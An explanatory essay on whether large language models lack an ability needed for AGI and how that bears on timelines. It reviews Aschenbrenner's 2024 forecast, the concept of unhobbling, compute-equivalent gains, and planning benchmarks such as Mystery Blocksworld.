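# Do large language models lack something AGI needs, and what would that do to AI timelines?

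## What the dispute is about

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that companies train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. LLMs have improved quickly as developers put more computation into them, and most forecasts of human-level AI within a few years extend that trend. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI able to do most cognitive work as well as most humans. Critics argue that LLMs lack some human way of thinking or learning that more computation will not supply, so the trend will stop short of AGI. The disagreement matters most for timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or another stated level of AI will arrive.

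### How an LLM is trained and used

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In pre-training, developers have the network predict each next token (a short word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

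Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does little except continue text. Developers make it useful through post-training, in which they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. This rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a program verifies as correct. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

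A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything it learns during a conversation depends on the text it is given (in-context learning) and is lost when that text is removed. Companies also build software around the model, called scaffolding, that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools and a memory, and feeds the results back in. A fair amount of the dispute arises because critics sometimes mean the model alone while their opponents mean the model with its scaffolding.

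Scaling means increasing what goes into a model, mainly computation ("compute") and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, which is ten- to thirtyfold a year, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters like this measure because overall performance has risen with it fairly predictably. But the report also notes that some abilities appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly, so the overall trend doesn't show whether further scaling will produce a particular ability.

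Developers can also scale inference, the compute a model uses while it works on a task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes this from the scaling of pre-training, which dominated from 2020 to 2023. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money on every task, so an ability that depends on heavy inference may exist and still be too expensive for most purposes.

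### Why AI research counts for so much

The job of AI researcher has a special place in these forecasts because more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to timelines in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI need not learn every job, because once it can automate AI research, the automated researchers can remove the remaining bottlenecks, such as those in robotics. On this account, a forecaster only has to estimate when AI will be able to automate AI research, which should happen well before it can automate other jobs.

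That also makes it matter more whether LLMs lack something AGI needs. Research consists largely of problems nobody has solved before, so if LLMs handle novelty badly, the feedback loop will be weak or never form.

AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. METR also cautioned that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous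 contributions to the essential stages of training, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, as AISI notes. A critic who thinks LLMs lack something would expect the lack to show up in the work people still do, so the speed-up is consistent with either side's view.

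### Reasoning, agency and unhobbling

Critics disagree about what is missing. The candidate with the longest literature is general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thinking that also works on problems unlike those in training. Another is agency, the pursuit of a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and adjusting. On the other side of the argument, Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His examples include chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolding and longer inputs.

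A new employee's first week shows how unhobbling, general reasoning and agency differ. Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper who gets nothing done on her first morning because she has no login and has not seen the ledgers. By the afternoon she has both and works well. The firm has unhobbled her without changing her abilities. She uses general reasoning when she finds two payments that fit no rule in the handbook and works out, step by step, that a supplier must have merged with a competitor halfway through the month. She needs agency to close the books by Friday. She writes to the warehouse for missing receipts, telephones when nobody answers, and changes her plan when she learns that half the receipts are wrong. A person can have a good deal of agency and still reason poorly about unfamiliar problems.

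Aschenbrenner used the same comparison. He wrote that GPT-4 resembled a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago, and that very long inputs might onboard a model much as a month in the office onboards a person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looked at similar behaviour and drew the opposite conclusion. By his estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small LLM tools for his own production work, and in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast he attributed the models' shortcomings to a lack of fundamental capabilities. In a later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that a truly humanlike AI could read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, so it should settle in faster than any person. He therefore took firms' difficulty in using the models as evidence that the models fall short.

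Aschenbrenner and Patel disagree about whether the model already has the ability and only lacks access, or lacks the ability itself. In principle, one could test this by giving the model every document and tool the employee has after a month on the job, then seeing whether it works as she does. If it does, it was hobbled; if not, she must have gained something else during that month. Patel suggests this is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job.

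### Three questions

In June 2024, eggsyntax, a writer on the forum LessWrong, broke the dispute into questions that others could debate. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* starts from LLMs' poor results on planning, scheduling and novel visual puzzles. It asks whether this apparent limitation is an illusion, whether scaling will remove it and, if scaling won't, whether scaffolding and tools can get around it.

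The apparent deficit could be an illusion because the tests are bad or because humans would fail them too. Almost nobody can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head, even though the rules are simple, and eggsyntax does not think that kind of failure should count against a machine. Successes can also mislead, because an LLM has read so much that a correct answer may be a small variation on an example from its training data. A useful test therefore needs problems that people find fairly easy and that are not in the training data, and such problems are hard to find.

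Theory does not settle whether scaling LLMs can lead to AGI. Mathematical results show that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, can in principle reason generally when it can write out intermediate steps. But they do not show that training on next-token prediction will ever produce weights that do so.

Scaffolding might get around this by letting an LLM pass a planning problem to a conventional planning program and read off the solution. In a post, eggsyntax worries that this would be too slow, because the model has to write out the request, wait, and then interpret the reply, much like a computer that keeps fetching data from disk because its working memory is too small. The delay might be worth it for a research problem, but it might not be for thinking that has to happen at every step of every task.

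Suppose the limitation is real, larger models keep it, and software around the models does not make up for it. Short timelines rest on bigger models and better use of them, and in that case neither would supply the missing ability. If AGI requires that ability, it has to come from somewhere else, and eggsyntax concluded that we would then be "at least one significant breakthrough away" from dangerous AGI. More than one may be needed, because filling one gap may expose another. In the comments on the post, eggsyntax added that the breakthrough would be of unknown difficulty, so nobody could predict its date from the progress of LLMs so far.

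The inference is valid, but two of its premises are weaker than they look. The first, that scaling won't supply the missing ability, covers only the next couple of orders of magnitude, so scaling could still supply it later. The second is that AGI needs the ability in full, which it may not, since most jobs seldom pose a problem that is new in every respect. In 2024 eggsyntax was undecided about whether the limitation was fundamental, but has since grown fairly confident that it is not. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the same writer's later overview, finds no architectural limit that would keep LLMs from scaling to AGI.

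### Four possible answers

The three questions leave four positions, and each treats the date differently.

- There is no gap. The failures come from faulty tests, or from tasks at which people would fail too. The forecaster can then extend the trend as it stands.
- There is a gap, and scaling closes it. As late as 2020, eggsyntax recalls, some in the field argued that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". On this view the trend still gives the date, namely the year in which models reach the necessary size.
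- There is a gap, and cheap engineering closes it. Models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The date then depends on when engineers find the fix, and progress may come in a jump that the compute curve does not show.
- There is a gap, and only a new learning method closes it. The trend alone then gives no date, because the date depends on a discovery.

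*A Bear Case* argues for the last position, forecasting that no known avenue of progress will be enough for AGI. Other defenders include Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He considers LLMs roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page that promotes an interview with him about his new company.

A need for a new method does not by itself mean that AGI is far away, though people often infer this. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the timeline depends on how much of a new paradigm is necessary. His list of landmarks in the development of today's models puts 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010), but only two between the first chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024).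 Half a dozen dates picked in hindsight are a poor basis for estimating a rate of discovery, but they do show how widely the gaps vary. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, listed continuous learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems in April 2026, yet by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

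LLMs might help to find the missing method. One commenter on eggsyntax's post expected them to become good enough at searching for better algorithms to find a successor to the transformer, which would then continue the search. eggsyntax replied that LLMs' trouble with planning is some evidence, though hardly conclusive, that they would be poor at such a search. In the same discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that a missing ingredient mostly makes the date of AGI less certain, because a smaller system that had it might overtake the trend.

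### Inability, unreliability and cost

People who say "LLMs cannot do X" often mean the weaker claim that LLMs do X unreliably, or that they need a lot of resources to do it. These three claims require different evidence and have different implications for when AGI might arrive.

On a long task, an unreliable model can look like one that lacks a necessary ability. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers whose argument eggsyntax reports, consider a model that fails 5% of the time at each step. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, its chance of completing 15 steps is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that chance to 86% without any new kind of thinking. Human workers catch many of their own mistakes, however, and if models were bad at this, that could itself be the missing ingredient.

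What a model seems able to do also depends on the success rate required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites software tests in which the best systems of late 2025 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but anyone who quotes a task length still has to state the success rate. eggsyntax takes unreliable success at a task as a sign that models will later do it reliably, since reliability has so far risen fairly predictably. The report is more cautious and says that reaching the success rates businesses need may require further innovations.

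When answers can be checked cheaply, paying for more attempts can make an unreliable model reliable. A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts needs 20 attempts on average, and 60 attempts give it about a 95% chance of at least one success. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the model repeatedly and keep the version that passes. A patient asking for a diagnosis has no such test, so the model stays unreliable for her however many answers she collects. In practice, a model is unable to solve a problem if its chance of success per attempt is zero, because extra attempts then don't help anyone.

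Inability is also by far the hardest of the three to establish. Results depend heavily on the prompt and on the examples in the test, so repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet. High cost is easier to demonstrate, but the evidence quickly goes out of date. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cost of correctly answering about half the questions in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly a thousandfold in less than two years.

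## Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast and its reliance on unhobbling

Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He set out his arithmetic, so readers can separate the measured trends he extended from his judgement of what LLMs can already do. His treatment of unhobbling rests on that judgement, and the forecast depends on unhobbling more than is apparent from his graphs.

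Aschenbrenner defined AGI in two ways. One definition is a system that could automate basically every job people can do remotely, which is a stricter standard than doing most cognitive work as well as most humans. The other, narrower definition is a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. His 2027 date depends mainly on the narrower definition, because he expected automated researchers to solve whatever problems remained.

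### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner began by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He likened GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-schooler's. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, imply that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. He credited better algorithms with another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total gain of 4.5 to 6 OOMs in effective compute, which combines the two.

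He then projected both trends forward at about 0.5 OOM a year each. Together they give 1 OOM a year, so four years would multiply effective compute by 10,000. Yet his best guess for the end of 2027 was about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four and three-quarter years before the end of 2027. He also thought computation alone would very likely grow by 2 OOMs and could plausibly grow by nearly 3, given rumours of a $100 billion cluster. Adding his 1 to 3 OOMs for algorithms gives his full range of 3 to 6. At his rates the fifth OOM takes a year, so it affects the forecast date but not the structure of the argument.

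He reasoned that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably take models from the level of a high-schooler to that of a PhD or beyond. The abstract of his talk that autumn, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), gives the same two rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year, which matches or exceeds his figure.

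Because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, Aschenbrenner spread his uncertainty about its arrival over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of calendar years. He expected the field to gain about 10 OOMs this decade and then slow down sharply, because spending on a single cluster can't grow far beyond a trillion dollars and chip designers can only specialise their chips for AI once. On this reasoning, the most probable year for AGI falls in this decade, but it could also come much later. The reasoning assumes that some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, which would be false if AGI needs an ingredient that scaling doesn't provide.

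Aschenbrenner worried about data more than any other input. He wrote that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and that Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Under the scaling rule he used, developers should increase data and model size in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires about ten times as much data, which the web does not have. He conceded a very real chance that this shortage would stall progress. But he guessed that laboratories would get around it by having models practise on problems instead of skimming text. He based this guess largely on deep learning having overcome earlier obstacles.

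### Three changes on top of the trend

The rising line in Aschenbrenner's main graph covers only base models and leaves out unhobbling, as he states in the caption and eggsyntax points out in a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. Progress in base models alone would lead to a far more knowledgeable chatbot, and he warned readers against picturing the future that way. He counted on longer inputs, longer deliberation and full use of a computer to turn that chatbot into something that could replace an employee.

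Aschenbrenner proposed using long inputs to solve what he called the onboarding problem, which is that a model, like a new hire, starts without background knowledge about the company. He had some evidence that models could learn this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in over a million tokens, and it learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its input.

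He also expected models to think for much longer. GPT-4 could coherently use a few hundred tokens on a problem, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and several months come to millions. Aschenbrenner estimated that going from hundreds of tokens to millions might be worth 3 OOMs of extra training compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He took the ratio from a study of the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more computation during play had the same effect as 1 OOM more in training. A Hex program can always check who has won, which helps it use extra time well. Most office work has no such score, so extra thinking may well replace less training compute there.

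Full computer use was the simplest of the three. Models would join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use ordinary software. ChatGPT in 2024 was more like a person shut in a box who could communicate only by text.

The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, messages its colleagues and works alone for weeks to complete a large project. Aschenbrenner thought this would take somewhat better base models than GPT-4, but possibly not much better ones. If so, most of the 5 OOMs would not be needed, and the date would depend on how quickly engineers unhobble the models. If unhobbling falls short, the same 5 OOMs would produce what he called expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He listed this among the ways his forecast could fail.

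### What an unhobbling is worth in years

Adding unhobbling to the forecast requires a common unit for improvements as different as a calculator and a better prompt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and Aschenbrenner cited their results. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is how much extra training compute would have raised the model's score by the same amount.

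To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C and measure its performance with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as much compute, so learning to use tools helped more there than that increase in compute would have. It showed no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

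Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use one typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. But some techniques made each use of the model far more expensive, as these examples from their survey show.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
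|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant gain in translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that tries out and compares many actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
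| InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and ratings | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers instead of running experiments, and the researchers who wrote those papers had reason to choose benchmarks that made their technique look good. Their main estimate for chain-of-thought prompting compares Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size, which inflates the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, the gain was much smaller. They also doubted that gains multiply when developers combine several techniques, since the totals would soon become absurdly large.

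Subject to those cautions, a gain can be converted into time by dividing its base-ten logarithm by the yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs. At 1 OOM a year, a tenfold gain is worth one year, a fivefold gain about eight months and a twentyfold gain about 16 months. If the trend implies that a plain model will reach some level of performance at the end of 2030, a technique with a tenfold gain on that task would bring the date forward to the end of 2029. Forecasters have to check that the trend does not already include the technique, or they will count its gain twice.

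The conversion also requires the ability to be latent, meaning that a plain model would reach the same performance with enough training compute. If the ability is absent, no value of C′ is large enough, so the ratio is undefined and the trend gives no date that the technique could bring forward.

Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent techniques, because a bare language model cannot browse the web or run code at any size, so no increase in size would let it match an agent that can. LATS is in the table only because bare models can also attempt that programming benchmark. A modest amount of software supplied the missing abilities in these cases, so an ability can be easy to add even when the gain from it is undefined. But nobody can predict from the compute trend when such an ability will arrive. Aschenbrenner's date depends on the step from chatbot to agent, which largely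 consists of adding abilities of this kind. The gains of 5 to 30 times that he quoted from the survey come mostly from techniques that raise a model's score on questions it could already attempt.

### Where critics pressed

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) disputed the forecast's starting point, arguing that GPT-4 was not as smart as a good high-schooler because high-schoolers can do many jobs it could not. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical teenager can't, but a teenager can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, and GPT-4 could not. If models are far better than students at some things and far worse at others, a single scale from preschool to PhD hides the weaknesses that would prevent a model from doing a job.

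Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing GPT-4 to a high-schooler was flawed and that the model's abilities were uneven, but argued that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that obvious hobbles explained most of the failures. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but he gave no rule for telling a hobble from a missing ability. Without one, a forecaster can attribute any failure to hobbling, which makes the comparison very hard to refute. Testing the hypothesis would require naming the fix in advance and predicting how much it should help.

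Critics found the account of unhobbling vague in other ways too. Kannegieter complained that Aschenbrenner argued for it in terms of what seemed possible or could happen. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax wrote that one of Aschenbrenner's categories, "posttraining improvements", was too vague to evaluate. Eggsyntax also thought that training on human feedback was unlikely to fix basic problems with reasoning.

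The vagueness is most serious on long deliberation. In the main text, Aschenbrenner suggested that small algorithmic improvements might be enough, perhaps a little reinforcement learning to teach a model to check its work and make plans. In a footnote on the same page, he wrote that the ability would require a new kind of training, because the internet contains almost no records of a person's complete thinking over a month-long project. If a model has to learn planning and error correction from a new kind of training, it is hard to say that it already had those abilities. Unhobbling is then close to adding the missing ingredient, and the forecast gives no separate estimate of how long that would take.

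Kannegieter also argued that unhobbling requires the general reasoning it is supposed to unlock. A model with a web browser still has to decide when to search and which page to believe. A model that breaks a problem into steps has to choose the right steps and carry out each one correctly. Toolformer's failure to benefit from its translator is a small example of this difficulty. His stronger claim, that LLMs cannot reason, has become less plausible since he made it.

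People had already tried to turn chatbots into agents by 2024, and the results provided some evidence for both sides. AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 list sub-tasks and work through them, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. A year later, eggsyntax called the results of such programs underwhelming and thought the most plausible explanation was trouble with planning and novelty. In one set of tests that Davidson and colleagues describe, agents could search a file system for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

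Aschenbrenner had a good reply in figures from METR. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the score to nearly 40%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so much of the ability seems to have been latent. But the tasks were short compared with those of the worker he had in mind. The best example of such a worker then available was Devin, an early attempt at an automated software engineer, and he acknowledged that he didn't know how well it worked in practice.

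In a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, Jan Kulveit offered a different explanation for the vagueness. He expected unhobbling to be one of the subjects on which Aschenbrenner had to stay vague to keep his confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. If OpenAI was working hard on making models better agents, a former employee could not describe the specific research. Kulveit gave no evidence for this conjecture. Aschenbrenner said he had used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

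Kannegieter allowed that nondisclosure agreements might be keeping the answers secret, but he thought readers should treat each missing answer as a gap until someone published it. He also noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said the company's internal models were not far ahead of the public ones. His rule is sensible for judging an argument, but it can mislead someone estimating a date, because secret work also speeds up progress.

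### What had arrived by December 2026

Models began to deliberate at length about three months after the forecast, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. This is Aschenbrenner's clearest success, because he had named both the problem and the method, reinforcement learning. The result also persuaded some doubters. At the top of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax added a note that o1-preview's results on planning puzzles should move readers significantly towards thinking that LLMs can reason generally. The quick release fits Kulveit's conjecture but doesn't confirm it, since Aschenbrenner had mentioned in a footnote that people were working on models that think before they speak.

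However, Aschenbrenner had hoped for models that could work independently for weeks, and that took longer. In late 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two hours, which was far short of his hope. Models have since managed much longer tasks, but a business expects an employee left alone for three weeks to succeed more than half the time.

Computer use followed soon after o1-preview. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version in which its model looked at screenshots, moved a cursor and typed. The company warned that it was still error-prone. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. So within eight months of the forecast, models could operate a computer in roughly the way Aschenbrenner had described, although they did it badly at first. Since then, models have been limited less by their access to computers than by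 their judgement about what to do with that access, which is the difficulty Kannegieter had raised.

Onboarding is the least successful of the three predictions. Models could already take long inputs when Aschenbrenner wrote, but it was unclear whether this would let them settle into a job. The difficulty Patel saw firms having with the models suggests that it did not, as does Hassabis's April 2026 list of unsolved problems. Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this in another footnote, where he observed that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, while developers had no equivalent way to move what a model learns from its input into its weights. Lengthening the input does not solve this learning problem.

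The drop-in worker had not arrived by December 2026, at least on the definition that matters most to his forecast. AI companies are the best place to look for one, since they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. At Anthropic, METR found that AI was speeding up research considerably, but it could not yet make major contributions to the essential stages of training without people. An agent that needs supervision is not a drop-in worker, though it is useful and goes well beyond the chatbots of 2024.

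Aschenbrenner offered another way to recognise a drop-in worker. He expected that firms would have to do a lot of tedious work to fit intermediate models into their business but very little to fit in a drop-in worker, so the value of AI to firms might jump when one appeared. By this test, the effort firms still put into rebuilding their processes around AI is evidence that they are using intermediate models.

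All this is evidence against his suggestion that base models not much better than GPT-4 might be enough. Base models have improved a great deal since then, and developers have added some version of all three changes, yet the worker he described does not exist. It is weaker evidence against his date of the end of 2027, because the changes may need to become more reliable before they produce such a worker. At 1 OOM a year, there is still time for the last of the five OOMs he was counting on.

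## Planning puzzles with blocks

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed. In 2024, some of the best evidence against this view came from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. LLMs often solved the puzzle in its usual wording but almost never did when researchers renamed everything in it, which suggested the models were recalling text about blocks instead of reasoning. Reasoning models have since done far better on both versions, and eggsyntax raised several published probabilities partly because of this.

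### The puzzle and its disguise

In Blocksworld, a hand has to rearrange blocks on a table, holding one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or from another block, as long as nothing is on top of it. It can then put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six moves and builds the tower from the bottom, putting B on C before A on B. A solver that moves C aside and immediately puts A on B achieves half the goal in four moves, but then has to take A off again before it can move B onto C.

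| Move | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The last column gives the same plan in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic in different words. An empty hand becomes "harmony", and "C is on A" becomes "object C craves object A". The instructions still state every rule, such as that attacking an object requires harmony, so a solver can find the plan without knowing what the words stand for. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves both versions equally well.

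LLMs are trained on a lot of text about stacking blocks, so they may be able to write a plausible plan for the plain version by adapting old examples. The new names remove that help. A model that fails both versions may just be bad at planning, but one that fails only the disguised version seems to depend on familiar words.

Earlier LLMs fitted this description. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported scores for ten of them on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks from their benchmark PlanBench. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best score on the plain version, 62.6%. (Eggsyntax's later summary gives 57.6%, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when the prompt included a worked example.) GPT-4 had the best score on the Mystery version, 4.3%, with a worked example in the prompt. Without one, no model solved more than 5 of the 600 Mystery puzzles,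 and most solved none.

### Was the disguise too hard to read?

In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax complained that the disguise made the puzzle needlessly hard. "Pain" is an odd thing to be true of an object, and objects do not normally "feast" one another, so the wording conflicts with how English works, which is what LLMs have learned best. Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits, which eggsyntax thought would be nearly incomprehensible to a person too. If so, the models may have failed to understand the puzzle before they tried to plan a solution.

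Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered this by giving GPT-4 a full glossary, explaining that the objects were really blocks, and suggesting that it translate the puzzle, solve it and translate the solution back. Its score rose to only 10%, compared with about 34% on the plain puzzles. Poor reading can't easily explain the remaining difference, because LLMs are good at translating between equivalent descriptions.

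Later experiments show that the choice of words still matters a lot. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open-source reasoning model, with many sets of replacement words. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, although the puzzles were logically identical. It did worst when the new words made sense together, as with planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated. Misleading meanings therefore seem to do more harm than odd wording. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the terms that describe the blocks a few at a time. One LLM's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40% with all of them renamed. It never refused a puzzle, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible moves.

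A score on Mystery Blocksworld reflects both planning ability and the ability to ignore what words usually mean. People would probably slow down too, so a fair test would compare the model's drop in performance with theirs.

### o1-preview

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within about a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. One reader of eggsyntax's follow-up post suspected that the puzzles were in its training data. Valmeekam and colleagues had partly guarded against this by making a new version with random strings. The model solved 37.3% of that version, well below its Mystery score, but earlier models had scored almost nothing.

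o1-preview did much worse on larger puzzles, solving only 23.6% of 110 plain puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 moves. A constant error rate per move can't explain a drop this steep. Even if every small puzzle had taken two moves and every large one forty, its 97.8% success rate on the small ones would imply 0.978^20, or 64%, on the large ones. The model must have made more errors per move as the puzzles grew. One possible cause is a limit on how long it could think, since the length of its reasoning levelled off on harder puzzles.

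It was also poor at identifying puzzles with no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 puzzles with impossible goals, such as block C on block D and D on C at once. It identified 27 of them as impossible and produced a complete but useless plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 puzzles, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved every solvable puzzle in the main sets, in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

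Valmeekam and colleagues classed o1-preview as a "large reasoning model", different in kind from an LLM, so its performance didn't contradict their claim that LLMs can't plan. Eggsyntax called this moving the goalposts. The label matters somewhat for timelines because it implies that reasoning training adds an ability LLMs lack, rather than unlocking one they already have. Even if that is true, OpenAI added the ability within three months of eggsyntax's first post.

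Kharlapenko and colleagues found some evidence for unhobbling. QwQ-32B solved 96% of plain puzzles and 35% of Mystery ones, while two ordinary models of the same size and family solved no Mystery puzzles. As QwQ-32B reasoned over thousands of tokens, its internal representation of "attack" grew more like its representations of other stand-ins for "pick up", so the representation increasingly encoded what the action did instead of what the word meant. When the researchers inserted these later representations into the early stages of new attempts, accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%.

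The base model, which had no reasoning training, showed much the same change when it read QwQ's reasoning. It could apparently already adapt to new meanings, but it did not write the long reasoning that makes this ability useful. However, producing such reasoning may be harder than following it.

### Fresh puzzles and stronger opponents

Small puzzles from a public benchmark left plenty of room for doubt. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. One domain was Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks, and others involved delivering packages, running a lift or pushing boxes around a grid. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, conventional planners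 had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The best of these was Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
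| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

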